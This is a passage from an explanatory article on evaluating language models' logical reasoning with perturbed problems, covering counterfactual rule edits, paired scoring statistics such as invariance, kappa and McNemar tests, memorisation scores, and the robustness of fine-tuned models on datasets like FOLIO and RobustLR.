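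Reversing the answer doesn't work for every inference. Suppose Ana either runs or swims, running makes her tired, and swimming makes her hungry. Then she is tired or hungry. If running instead makes her *not* tired, she might run and be neither tired nor hungry, or swim and be hungry. The conclusion is now Uncertain, not False. The same happens with four of the eight rules that Hoppe and colleagues changed. "No" is still right for these problems if it means "this doesn't follow", but anyone who converts them to the three-answer format should not label them False.

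Longer arguments have the same problem. If the rule is changed to say that people with a permit or a pass may *not* use the garage, then "Dana may use the garage" is False. But "Dana has signed the safety form" becomes Uncertain, because the rule about signing covers only people who may use the garage.

### Added sentences that aren't irrelevant

Hoppe and colleagues also tested whether irrelevant sentences distract a model. They took some from Wikipedia articles and others from FOLIO, and wrote 22 that are true by definition, such as "True is not false." They added one, two or four at a time, always at the start of the text, so that no new sentence could come between a pronoun and the person it refers to. Adding each of the three kinds to both the original and the counterfactual problems gave six changed versions of the dataset, and the counterfactual problems without irrelevant sentences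 made a seventh.

In deduction, adding a premise never invalidates a conclusion that already follows. If a problem's answer is True or False, it therefore stays the same unless the new sentence contradicts the premises. "Lee may use the garage" would contradict them because it implies that Lee signed the form. Problems whose answer is Uncertain need more care because a new premise can settle the question. In the version requiring both documents, adding "everyone with a staff permit also has a visitor's pass" changes Dana's answer to True.

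Jiang and Zhai avoid such interactions by using separate people in their added sentences. This works for their questions, which compare two named people, but not for every conclusion. For example, in the version requiring both documents, "someone has signed the safety form" is Uncertain. Adding that Sam, who is new to the problem, has both a permit and a pass makes it True.

### Recomputing the answer

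A theorem prover can handle most of these cases. To find out whether a conclusion follows, it typically assumes the opposite and looks for a contradiction. The garage problem's formulas are:

Permit(dana)
∀x ((Permit(x) ∨ Pass(x)) → Garage(x))
∀x (Garage(x) → Signed(x))
¬Signed(lee)

Now assume ¬Signed(dana). By the third formula, Dana may not use the garage, and by the second, Dana has neither a permit nor a pass. But by the first formula, Dana has a permit, which is a contradiction, so the conclusion is True. To identify a False conclusion, the tester runs the prover again, this time assuming the conclusion itself.

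When ∧ replaces ∨ in the second formula, neither assumption leads to a contradiction, so the answer is Uncertain. But a prover that runs out of time has not shown that there is no contradiction, because a longer search might have found one. It is safer to find two situations that fit the premises, one where the conclusion is true and one where it is false. Here, Dana could have a pass and have signed the form, or have no pass and not have signed it.

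Running the prover on every changed problem also protects against mistakes in a scheme. Two tables in RobustLR's appendix give False as the answer to q when the rule is "if p then q" and p is a fact, when it should be True. Hoppe and colleagues' list of negated rules gives b as the conclusion from "a or not b" and "not a", when it should be "not b". These are probably misprints and may not affect the datasets, but anyone who used the schemes as printed would repeat the errors.

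The LGMT software tests each new rule for changing formulas before using it. Zhou, Fang and Zheng have it apply the rule to five sample formulas, and the Z3 solver checks whether the results are equivalent to the originals. This will reject many faulty rules, but a rule could pass on all five samples and still fail on a more complicated formula, so each changed problem still needs to be checked.

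A prover can't check whether the English matches the formula. One way to check is to have someone who hasn't seen the formulas or the expected answer solve the changed problem and mark any ambiguous sentences. If their answer differs from the prover's, either they made a mistake or the text doesn't mean what the tester intended. A second reader can usually settle which. The tester should also compare the new sentence with the old one, since a faithful translation of a wrong formula would pass every other check.

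## Scoring a model on changed problems

As with FOLIO's shuffled premises, a model's total score can stay the same even when many of its answers switch between right and wrong. A model that gets 80 out of 100 problems right both before and after rewording may have solved as few as 60 of them in both forms. To find the actual number, a tester has to match each changed problem with its original and score the two answers together.

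### Scoring answers in pairs

Jiang and Zhai, whose problems ask who is in front of whom in a line, sort the pairs into three groups. R is the share of pairs with both answers right (robust correctness), D is the share with both wrong, and U is the share with exactly one right. Every pair belongs to one group, so

R + D + U = 1

A pair in R contributes two right answers and a pair in U contributes one, which gives

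mean accuracy = R + U/2

If the only possible answers are "yes" and "no", and the change preserves the right answer, two wrong answers must also be the same answer. So

invariance = R + D

With lines of 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 got 77.5% of the original problems right and 68.5% of the reworded ones. Given those two figures, R, the share solved in both wordings, could be anywhere from 46.0% to 68.5%, depending on how far the failures overlap. Scoring the problems in pairs gives an R of 56.8% and a U, the share solved in only one wording, of 32.7%, which leaves about 10.5% for D, the share solved in neither. Mean accuracy was therefore 56.8 + 16.4, or about 73.2%, and invariance was 67.3%. Mean accuracy alone would overstate how many problems the model solved in both wordings.

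FOLIO problems have three possible answers, so two wrong answers can differ. If the right answer is True and the model answers False and then Uncertain, the pair belongs in D even though the answers differ. The formula for mean accuracy still holds, but R + D is only an upper limit on invariance.

Invariance is the wrong measure for edits that change the correct answer. When "or" becomes "and" in the garage rule, a model has to give two different answers to get both versions right. R, D and U still work because they record only whether each answer was right. On such pairs, a model that always answers True would have a U of 100% and an R of zero.

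### Correcting for a favourite answer

A model can also reach high invariance by saying "yes" to almost everything. Suppose it says "yes" 90% of the time, whatever the problem. Two of its answers will both be "yes" with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and both "no" with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01, so they will agree 82% of the time by chance. Jiang and Zhai correct for this with

κ = (invariance − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

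If this model's invariance is 82%, the level expected by chance, κ is 0. If it is 91%, halfway between chance and perfect agreement, κ is 0.5.

The correction can separate models with similar invariance. On lines of 1,024 people, invariance was 67.3% for GPT-4.1 and 67.0% for GPT-5, but κ was 0.30 and 0.16, respectively. The formula implies that GPT-4.1 gave its more common answer about 63% of the time and GPT-5 about 73%, so more of GPT-5's agreement could have come from its preference for one answer.

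For a three-answer task, chance agreement is the sum of the three squared shares. If a model always gives the same answer, κ is undefined because its formula divides zero by zero. κ measures agreement, not correctness, so a model that gave the wrong answer to every yes-or-no question could score a perfect 1.

### Testing whether accuracy changed

GPT-5-mini got 70.0% of the original ordering problems right and 72.0% of the reworded ones, over 1,800 pairs of all lengths. In 278 pairs it went from right to wrong, and in 314 from wrong to right. The McNemar test uses only these 592 pairs, since the others don't affect the difference in accuracy. If rewording had no overall effect on accuracy, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss, and about 296 would go each way. The test statistic is

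(|278 − 314| − 1)² / (278 + 314) = 35² / 592 ≈ 2.07

This is below 3.84, the usual threshold for significance at the 5% level. Chance alone would produce an imbalance this large about 15% of the time. (With 25 or fewer changes, Jiang and Zhai calculate the coin-toss probabilities exactly.) The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from a fall of about 0.6 points to a rise of about 4.6.

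So there is no good evidence that rewording changed GPT-5-mini's accuracy. But in 592 of the 1,800 pairs (32.9%), the model got one version right and the other wrong. The McNemar test can't detect this instability because it compares the number of pairs that changed from right to wrong with the number that changed from wrong to right, and here the two are nearly equal.

A tester who compares many models or many kinds of change will also find some "significant" differences by chance. Jiang and Zhai use Holm's correction, which sets a stricter threshold. With eight comparisons, the smallest p-value must be below 0.05/8, the next below 0.05/7, and so on, and the procedure stops at the first p-value that fails. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, applies such corrections across every comparison, including any a researcher might prefer to leave out.

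### Sending the same prompt twice

Rewording doesn't cause all of GPT-5-mini's instability either. Models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. A model with an 80% chance of solving each yes-or-no problem in any wording would have an R of 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, a D of 4% and a U of 32%, even though the wording has no effect on it.

The simplest control is to send the original prompt again. When Jiang and Zhai did this, GPT-5-mini gave the same answer 75.1% of the time, compared with 67.1% when they changed the wording. About 25% of its answers would have changed anyway, and rewording added only 8 points. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer 96.4% of the time on identical prompts and 87.9% on reworded ones. Rewording added about as much instability as it did for GPT-5-mini, but it accounted for most of GPT-4.1's total.

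This subtraction is only approximate. Jiang and Zhai repeated the original prompts but not the reworded ones, and a model's answers may vary more on the reworded ones. Repeating both would be better. *Is Long-to-Short a Free Lunch?* (2025) subtracts a model's own inconsistency separately for each question and replaces any negative result with zero. With few samples per question, this will exaggerate the effect, because it removes random errors that push a result below zero but keeps those that raise it.

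Repeating the prompt also can't show which part of an edit changed the answer. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. Paraphrasing a sentence changed 14.1% of the answers, a statistically indistinguishable share, so the 14.9% alone is not evidence of gender bias. The paper also reanalysed an earlier study that had reported sensitivity to patients' gender and to writing style. Against a paraphrase baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, about what chance would produce at the 5% level.

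The same problem affects logic tests with absurd or counterfactual premises. Replacing "the safety form" with "the moon" makes the garage problem absurd, but it also changes the words. A suitable control would replace "the safety form" with something plausible, such as "the visitors' book". The absurdity matters only if the moon version causes more errors than the visitors' book version. Yang and colleagues also matched the size of the edits, since larger edits probably disturb a model more. They asked for paraphrases that changed nearly the same fraction of the text as the targeted edit.

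### A score for memorisation

A model that has trained on a puzzle may have memorised its answer. Xie and colleagues look for this with a score called LiMem, which is high when a model solves many puzzles but fails on slightly changed versions of them:

LiMem = accuracy × (1 − consistency ratio)

The consistency ratio is the share of solved puzzles that the model also solves after the change. Suppose a model solves 90 out of 100 Knights and Knaves puzzles, and 54 of those 90 after one person's statement changes. The consistency ratio is 54/90 = 0.6, and LiMem is 0.9 × (1 − 0.6) = 0.36. The model solved 36 of the 100 puzzles only in their original form, and these are the pairs in U that went from right to wrong. LiMem ignores pairs that went from wrong to right. It works for edits that change the answer because it compares the model's answer to each version with the right answer for that version.

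We would expect a model that had memorised the training puzzles to get a high score on them, but a high score may have other causes. The changed puzzles may be harder, or the model may be unreliable in general. A model with an 80% chance of solving any version would score 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 without having memorised anything. In the version where knights lie and knaves tell the truth, a fine-tuned Llama3-8B scored about 0.8, which Xie and colleagues suggest may reflect an assumption that knights are honest. If so, the score reflects a failure to accept an unusual premise rather than memory of particular puzzles.

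Removing a puzzle from the training data, retraining the model and checking whether its answer changes would give more direct evidence of memorisation. *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) distinguishes this definition of memorisation from the one based on changed problems, and leaves open whether the same mechanism is behind both. Retraining takes a lot of compute, which helps explain the appeal of LiMem. It takes less compute to also calculate the score on new puzzles of the same kind. The model can't have memorised those, so the score points towards memorisation only if it is higher on the training puzzles than on the new ones.

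A low LiMem score is ambiguous because a model that solves no puzzles scores zero, as does one that solves every version of every puzzle. Xie and colleagues therefore treat a low score as a sign of reasoning only when accuracy is high.

Differences in accuracy have a similar weakness. *MemoReason* (2026) compares models' accuracy on factual material and on versions with fictitious replacements. Llama-3.1-8B fell by 1.4 points, from 78.3% to 76.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell by 3.4 points, from 95.7% to 92.3%. Claude was still far more accurate on the fictitious versions, but its error rate rose by 78%, compared with 6% for Llama. The difference between the two models' declines therefore looks much larger when measured by the relative increase in errors than by points of accuracy. Publishing both accuracies lets readers calculate either measure.

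### Asking about a statement and its negation

Another way to look for inconsistency is to leave the premises alone and ask two questions. Does "Dana has signed the safety form" follow? Does "Dana has not signed the safety form" follow? Mohammad and Hasan (2026), in *Coherence Under Commitment*, instructed models to answer YES if the conclusion followed and NO if it didn't. The right pattern depends on the problem:

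| Right answer | Statement follows? | Negation follows? | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | YES | NO | 1 |
| False | NO | YES | 1 |
| Uncertain | NO | NO | 0 |

Two YES answers contradict each other if the premises are consistent. Mohammad and Hasan used the probabilities that the model assigned to YES and NO instead of collecting written answers. This avoids random variation between runs. The commitment score is the probability of YES to the first question plus the probability of YES to the second. The contradiction score is the amount by which the commitment score exceeds 1, or zero if it doesn't.

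A model that answers NO to every question therefore never contradicts itself. If it gives YES a probability of 0.05 on both questions about Dana, its commitment is 0.1 and its contradiction score is zero. It looks perfectly coherent only because it never answers that anything follows.

To convert the probabilities into FOLIO's three answers, Mohammad and Hasan chose True if YES had a probability of at least 0.6 for the statement and led the negation by at least 0.1. They chose False in the reverse case, and Uncertain otherwise. "Coverage" is the share of problems that received True or False. They tested four small models, with 1 to 3 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers), on 204 FOLIO validation problems:

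| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Accuracy when answering True or False | Mean commitment | Problems with a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 44.1% | 41.7% | 56.5% | 1.16 | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 40.2% | 30.9% | 50.8% | 0.67 | 46.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.2% | 7.4% | 80.0% | 0.12 | 6.4% |
| TinyLlama-1.1B | 34.3% | 79.4% | 34.6% | 1.70 | 100% |

Qwen2.5-3B contradicted itself least, but it answered True or False only about 15 times. Of those answers, 12 (80%) were right, which is too small a sample to show much. A ranking by contradictions alone would put it first, although it was less accurate overall than two of the other models. TinyLlama tended to answer YES whichever question it was asked.

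Mohammad and Hasan call Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour abstention, and argue that an ideal model would have a commitment of 1 on every problem. That can't be right for FOLIO. When the answer is Uncertain, the correct response to both questions is a confident NO, so commitment should be 0. By their count, 62 of the 204 problems are Uncertain, and a perfect model's mean commitment would be about 0.70. Low commitment is a fault only where something does follow. The better evidence against Qwen2.5-3B is that it gave Uncertain for about 94% of the True problems, 92% of the False ones and 97% of the Uncertain ones, so it hardly distinguished between them. (These shares imply 12 True or False answers instead of 15, a discrepancy that doesn't affect the conclusion.)

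By the same count of labels, a model that always answered True would score about 39%, more than Qwen2.5-3B or TinyLlama scored. The study shows how a coherence score can mislead, but it provides little evidence about models that can do the task.

Adding "not" to a sentence doesn't always negate it, either. One example pairs "John will get a headache when he does not have coffee" with "John will *not* get a headache when he does not have coffee". If both are "if... then" statements, they aren't opposites, because both are true if John never goes without coffee. The true negation is that John goes without coffee and gets no headache. A tester can avoid this problem by negating the formula and then translating the result. Counting a problem as solved only when both answers are right also prevents a model from scoring well by always answering NO.

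### Missing answers

Some responses contain no usable answer, because the model ignored the requested format or reached its limit on output length. Leaving them out can make a model look much better than it is. Jiang and Zhai gave Qwen3.5-27B up to 24,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for its reasoning:

| | Original | Reworded | Invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished answers only | 100.0% | 99.6% | 99.9% |
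| All prompts, unfinished counted as failures | 87.0% | 79.1% | 75.4% |

Across all prompts, accuracy is 7.9 points lower on the reworded problems, but nearly all of that drop comes from responses that hit the length limit before finishing. When the model finished, it was almost always right. The second row is the relevant one for someone who needs answers within that limit. Finding out whether the model can follow the reworded argument would require testing again with a higher limit, since the unfinished problems may also be the hardest.

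Raising the token limit often helps. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) reports that raising it from 1,024 to 5,120 reduced the share of responses with no extractable answer from 9.8% to 3.3%. Format problems can also distort comparisons between models. In *Unsolvability Ceiling in Multi-LLM Routing* (2026), the scoring program couldn't read 12.4% of the smallest model's answers on one benchmark, compared with 5.4% of the largest model's. The paper recommends a limit that cuts off fewer than 5% of responses. *ArgGYM* (2026), a reasoning benchmark, counts missing answers as failures in its main score and separately reports the success rate among responses that contain an answer. This seems the best practice, provided the tester also reports separate missing-answer rates for the original and changed problems.

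### How many problems and how many attempts

Jiang and Zhai calculate that with 200 pairs and an invariance of 85%, the 95% confidence interval extends 4.9 points either way. At 50% it extends 6.9 points. FOLIO's corrected validation set has 202 conclusions, so its results are about as imprecise. If 40 of the 202 answers changed between right and wrong, the McNemar test would reach significance only if at least 27 of them changed in the same direction, a difference of about 7 points in accuracy. A tester would need about 625 problems, three times as many as the set contains, to have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point fall when a fifth of the answers change.

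Averaging over several attempts at each problem makes a model's score more precise, but the gain is limited. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, separates the variation between problems from the variation between attempts at the same problem, and averaging reduces only the second. In Miller's example, the model's chance of solving a problem is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Two attempts per problem then reduce the total variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of attempts can reduce it by more than two thirds.

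The gain can be larger when both sets of answers are for the same problems, because differences in difficulty partly cancel out. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) gives the example of two models tested on a 164-problem programming benchmark. Their scores had to differ by about 11 points to be significantly different when Wang treated them as unrelated, but by only 2 to 4 points after Wang matched the problems and averaged over attempts. The same method applies to comparing one model's scores on original and changed problems, though the figures may not be exactly the same because Wang compared different models.

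Repeated attempts also give a better estimate of R. If a model solves the original version of a problem in 8 out of 10 attempts and the changed version in 5 out of 10, the probability that two randomly chosen attempts, one at each version, are both correct is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Averaging this probability over all the problems gives R.

Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature to make its answers less random, unless the lower setting is the one under study. Temperature controls how readily the model produces less likely words. At a temperature of zero, a model with a 60% chance of giving the right one-word answer would always give it, and one with a 40% chance never would. This removes the variation between attempts but pushes the scores on individual problems to the extremes, which can increase the variation between problems.

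All these calculations assume that the problems are independent, but FOLIO's aren't. Its 202 validation conclusions share 73 sets of premises, so a model that misreads one premise may get several conclusions wrong. If a model got either all or none of the conclusions right for each set of premises, the confidence interval would be about 1.7 times as wide as the simple formula gives. On one reading comprehension benchmark, Miller found that allowing for shared passages tripled the standard error.

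A model's answers to several rewordings of one problem aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) deals with this by resampling whole questions, each with all its paraphrases, to see how much the result varies. For FOLIO, the unit to resample is the whole story, with all its conclusions and every changed version of them. Ten paraphrases of each conclusion would produce 2,020 answers, but from only 73 stories.

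## How models fine-tuned on logic datasets perform when problems change

The first models fine-tuned on program-generated logic problems had near-perfect scores on new problems from the same program. The problems came from RuleTaker, a dataset that Clark, Tafjord and Richardson published in 2020. Its program generates facts and rules, works out what follows from them, and writes everything in simple English, such as "If Charlie is tall, then Gary is kind." Liu and colleagues describe two versions of RuleTaker's 2021 successor, ProofWriter. The closed-world version counts anything the premises don't prove as false, while the open-world version labels a statement Unknown if the premises neither prove nor disprove it, as FOLIO does.

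High scores on problems generated by the same program as the training data can't show whether models have learned to deduce. Most published tests that change the problems use datasets like RuleTaker, and direct tests of models trained on FOLIO are much rarer.

### Swapped connectives and rewritten rules

Sanyal and colleagues fine-tuned models on generated problems and tested them with RobustLR. They made four training sets of 50,000 problems each. One used only "not", one used "and" and "not", one used "or" and "not", and one used all three. The last set covers every form of rule in the tests, so when a model trained on it fails, the reason can't be that the form of rule was unfamiliar.

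The contrast sets contain small edits, such as adding a condition to a rule, many of which change the answer. The score is a weighted F1, which runs from 0 to 1. For each label, F1 combines the share of the model's uses of that label that were right with the share of that label's problems that the model found. The weighted version then averages the labels according to how common they are. Sanyal and colleagues calculated it for each original problem together with its edited versions, and averaged over the originals. These are the results for models trained on all three operators:

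| | Familiar problems | "And" edits | "Or" edits | "Not" edits | Average over edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| T5-Large | 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| T5-3B | 0.92 | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| T5-11B | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| People | – | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.88 |

The human scores are rough because they come from only three computer science graduate students, who solved 30 problems from each set. But even the best model scores 0.27 lower, a gap too large for the small sample to explain.

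On the "and" scheme, T5-Large scored lower than a model that always answered Uncertain would, and RoBERTa scored barely higher, although both had near-perfect scores on familiar problems. Always answering Uncertain would score about 0.42 on this set, because four of the seven versions have that answer.

RoBERTa did better when it had been trained on the operator being tested. On the "and" edits, it scored 0.56 after training on "and" and "not", but 0.39 after training on "or" and "not". On the "or" edits, the first model scored 0.53 and the second 0.61. Training on all three operators didn't give the best score on both sets of edits, since that model scored 0.61 on "or" but only 0.44 on "and".

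When Sanyal and colleagues grouped the edits by operator, the models did worst on those that used only negation. The table doesn't show this clearly because its "and" and "or" sets also include edits that add a "not". Adding a negation to an "or" edit lowered the score by about 25% on average. People also found negation hardest, but by a much smaller margin.

Larger models did better, though T5-11B was still far from human performance. RoBERTa's scores rose with more training data, then levelled off. Removing the Uncertain label from training and testing narrowed the gap but did not close it.

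The models did much better on equivalent rewrites, which don't change the answer. Averaged over the contrapositive and the two distributive laws, T5-Large scored 0.89, T5-3B 0.84 and T5-11B 0.83, compared with 0.91 for people. T5-Large scored 0.98 on rewrites that combined two rules with the same result into one rule using "or", and 0.77 on contrapositives, where people scored 0.81.

However, the scoring here is generous. If each group contains one original and one rewrite with the same answer, a model that gets only one of them right still earns an F1 of 0.67. T5-Large solved nearly all the familiar problems, so a score of 0.77 would mean that it solved only about a third of the contrapositive versions. People were scored the same way, so the comparison with them is still fair. Relative to people, fine-tuned models had much more trouble with edits to the logic than with equivalent rewrites.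 We would expect this from a model that is not sensitive enough to the connectives, since it can answer many rewrites correctly without taking them into account.

### Duplicated premises and moved facts

RobustLR's problems can require several steps, and a model might fail on long arguments for reasons that have little to do with robustness. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025), in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, therefore used problems that take at most three steps. One of their examples has these premises:

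- Alice is not judgmental or Alice is sincere.
- Alice is judgmental or Alice is timid.
- Alice is not timid.

Alice is either judgmental or not. If she is, she is sincere by the first premise, and if she isn't, she is timid by the second. So she is sincere or timid, and since she isn't timid, she is sincere. This proof takes two steps and uses three premises. In a problem with zero steps, the conclusion is one of the premises.

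Every premise is either a single fact, which may be negative, or two such facts joined by "or". A program draws the premises at random, one at a time, and discards any that would contradict those already kept. It then picks a fact as the conclusion, and the model has to decide whether that fact follows from the premises. If it doesn't, the number of steps is the number of rounds of one-step inferences that can be made before nothing new appears.

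Ariyani and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on 100,000 of these problems, each with 2 to 50 premises. They balanced the training set so that each number of steps was equally common, and half the conclusions at each number of steps followed from the premises. The models had to answer directly, without writing out any reasoning.

One of the three test sets of 1,000 problems came from the same process as the training data. The other two used methods from earlier work by Zhang and colleagues, called rule priority and label priority. Rule priority generates the facts and rules first and then derives what follows, while label priority first sets which statements will be true and then chooses rules that fit. Both sets contain only positive facts and rules equivalent to "if p then q". The training program could also produce these forms, so it isn't obvious that the problems count as out-of-distribution.

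All the fine-tuned models were perfect on problems with zero steps. At three steps, the results were:

| Fine-tuned model | Same process | Rule priority | Label priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 97.2% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |
| Mistral-7B | 98.4% | 93.2% | 85.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.4% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
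| Phi-4-mini | 94.4% | 90.0% | 78.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 97.6% | 90.0% | 78.0% |

The average score falls from 97.2% on the familiar process to 92.8% on rule priority and 84.2% on label priority. Always giving the same answer should score about 50%, so Llama-3.2-3B lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

Ariyani and colleagues' results don't support their claim that all the fine-tuned models did considerably worse on the two unfamiliar sets. Llama-3.1-8B scored slightly higher on label priority than on the familiar process, and Ministral-8B lost only 1.2 points. If the test sets are split equally by depth, with 250 problems at each, those differences are one and three problems. The three smallest models all fell sharply, but size doesn't fully explain the losses, because Qwen2.5-7B lost 23 points and the similarly sized Llama-3-8B lost only 3.

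These comparisons also use different problems in each test set, so they don't show how a model responds when a particular problem changes. To find out, Ariyani and colleagues looked for differences in presentation between the sets and found two, neither of which affects the correct answer. The label-priority problems sometimes repeat a premise, and both unfamiliar sets put all the plain facts at the end, while the training data mixes them in with the other premises.

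They then made both changes deliberately to test Llama-3.1-8B, one of the two models that had held up best. Adding up to ten copies of existing premises to the end of the list clearly lowered its accuracy on the two unfamiliar sets. Moving all the facts to the start lowered accuracy more than any other arrangement, by up to 14% on rule priority. Shuffling the premises affected accuracy even on the familiar set, because the consistency check during generation had influenced where facts tended to appear.

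A model that scored 97% to 98% on all three test sets was still sensitive to the order of the premises. Its scores stayed stable partly because the unfamiliar sets happened to put the facts at the end rather than the start. Adding duplicates and rearranged facts to the training data reduced this sensitivity but didn't eliminate it.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning can produce brittle models, but it applies to models with about 3 to 8 billion parameters that answer immediately. Ariyani and colleagues acknowledge that a chain of thought might make these models more robust, especially with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model without this fine-tuning, scored at least 98% at every depth on all three sets, so even in early 2025 these problems weren't hard for a model that could work through them before answering.

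### Puzzles the models had already seen

Training can also make a model good at particular problems. Xie and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini on Knights and Knaves puzzles, with a separate model for each number of people from two to eight. Each training set had 1,000 puzzles, except the two-person set, which had 200 because so few two-person puzzles are possible. Some models trained only on the final answers, and others also trained on reasoning steps written by a program.

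GPT-4o-mini reached nearly 100% accuracy on the three- and five-person puzzles it was trained on, whether or not the training included reasoning steps. Llama3-8B also learned many of the puzzles but struggled when the training included the steps, which Xie and colleagues attribute to its limited capacity.

LiMem, the share of puzzles that a model solves in their original form but not after a change, was around 50% on training puzzles with eight people, so the models solved at most about half of these puzzles in both versions. LiMem was higher for larger puzzles, and higher when a person's statement changed than when only the names or wording did. It was generally lower for GPT-4o-mini than for Llama3-8B.

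Xie and colleagues also calculated the scores for new puzzles, which helps rule out general unreliability as the cause. The fine-tuned models were generally more accurate but less consistent on the training puzzles than on the new ones, so they had probably memorised some of the answers.

The models did worst on the version in which knights lie, solving almost none of the puzzles. Random guessing would solve about a quarter of the two-person puzzles, so an accuracy near zero suggests a consistent mistake. A model that solved the puzzles correctly under the usual definitions would get every answer wrong, because it would call every knight a knave and every knave a knight.

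Yet the same training improved the models on puzzles they couldn't have memorised. A model trained on puzzles with a given number of people generally did better than the original model on puzzles with any other number. The gains were larger on puzzles with up to six people. Llama3-8B improved more after 50 passes through the training data than after five. Models improved even when they were trained only on the answers, with no examples of how to reach them.

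Memorisation and consistency also increased together. As Llama3-8B trained for longer, its LiMem score on the training puzzles went up, but the share of solved puzzles that it failed after a change went down. Both can happen because LiMem is accuracy multiplied by that share. For example, if a model solved 30% of the puzzles early in training and failed 80% of those after a change, its LiMem would be 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24. If it later solved 90% and failed 55% of those after a change, its LiMem would be about 0.50. The memorisation score would have roughly doubled, and the share of puzzles solved in both versions would have risen from 6% to about 40%.

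Fine-tuning may therefore have improved a model even if the model's accuracy drops when problems change. To judge whether it helped, a tester has to compare the fine-tuned model with the original model on the changed problems, as well as comparing the fine-tuned model's own scores on the unchanged and changed problems.

### Models trained on FOLIO

The experiments so far use training sets of up to 100,000 generated problems. FOLIO has 1,001 training problems written by experts, in much more varied English, so a model trained on it may fail in different ways.

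The fine-tuned models in the original FOLIO paper got at most 65.9% right, but some of them couldn't write a chain of thought. Han and colleagues fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa with an extra classification layer, so these models could only choose one of the three labels.

A larger model did much better. In *LLM-ARC*, Kalyanpur, Saravanakumar and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-4 on the 1,001 problems, and it got 80.7% of the validation set right. GPT-4 Turbo without fine-tuning got 67% when asked directly and 74.1% with a chain of thought. OpenAI didn't offer fine-tuning for GPT-4 Turbo, so part of the gap may come from comparing different models. The 80.7% is also better than it looks, because some of FOLIO's labels are wrong and even a perfect reasoner would lose points on them.

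Kalyanpur and colleagues also trained a version of GPT-4 to write out the problem's formulas before answering. It scored 78.2%, about five fewer correct answers. They don't settle on a reason, but errors in FOLIO's formulas may have contributed. The fine-tuned models served as a comparison for their main interest, a system in which a model writes a logic program for a solver to run. They tested all of them on the unchanged published problems, so the results don't measure robustness.

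*Are you Talking Logic to Me?* (August 2026) looks more like a perturbation test. Abi Akl, Gandon and colleagues translated FOLIO into several formal notations and fine-tuned two sizes of Flan-T5, a small language model. They did the same with P-FOLIO, a related dataset, using 144 problems for training and 61 for testing. On P-FOLIO, the larger model had an F1 score of 0.688 in English, 0.510 in a notation that writes "forall" and "implies" as words, and 0.278 in standard first-order logic. The smaller model scored 0.126 in English but 0.350 in a notation built mostly from plus and minus signs.

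The same logic was easier to learn in some forms than in others. But Abi Akl and colleagues trained a separate model for each notation, or combination of notations, and tested it in that same form. A perturbation test would mean training a model in English and then giving it the same problems in another notation. The P-FOLIO scores are also hard to interpret because the test is so small. Always answering True would give an F1 of about 0.2 under the usual ways of averaging over labels, so the smaller model scored below this baseline in English.

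Fine-tuned models can also do worse when only the prompt changes and the problems stay the same. *Logical Phase Transitions* (2026) reports drops on FOLIO when models fine-tuned on formal reasoning datasets, including FOLIO itself, received chain-of-thought prompts. The paper suggests that training focused on formal logic doesn't match FOLIO's demands on language understanding and common sense. This explanation is plausible for the models trained on ProofWriter, but less so for those trained on FOLIO, whose training problems make the same demands. The FOLIO-trained models may instead have learned to give a label immediately.

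### Withdrawing a premise

In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?* (November 2026), Park, Lim and Choi came closest to a full perturbation test. They asked models a question, withdrew one of the premises, and asked again. For example, if the premises are that every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat, and Anna is a teacher, the conclusion "Milo is an animal" is True. It remains True if the premise about Anna is withdrawn, but becomes Uncertain if the premise about Milo is withdrawn.

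Withdrawing a premise means that the model may no longer use it, not that the premise is false. The original text and the model's first answer stay in the conversation, so the model has to ignore the withdrawn sentence. For each problem, Park and colleagues made one version in which the answer should stay the same and one in which it should change to Uncertain, and they checked both answers with a solver.

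They fine-tuned five models with LoRA, a method that adds a small set of trainable numbers to a model and leaves the original ones alone. The models again gave their answers without a chain of thought. These are their accuracies on FOLIO after the withdrawal:

| Model | Answer should stay, before training | After training | Answer should change, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
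| Qwen3-4B | 35.6% | 72.0% | 91.0% | 92.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.6% | 61.8% | 99.2% | 96.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 7.2% | 29.0% | 89.8% | 98.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12.2% | 63.8% | 97.0% | 96.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.4% | 57.0% | 90.6% | 94.8% |

Before training, the models behaved much as if withdrawing any premise made the answer Uncertain. They averaged 20.6% when the answer should have stayed the same and 93.5% when it should have changed. A model that always followed that rule would score 0% and 100%. Training raised the first average to 56.7% without lowering the second, but the five models still answered wrongly in 28% to 71% of the cases where nothing relevant to the answer had changed.

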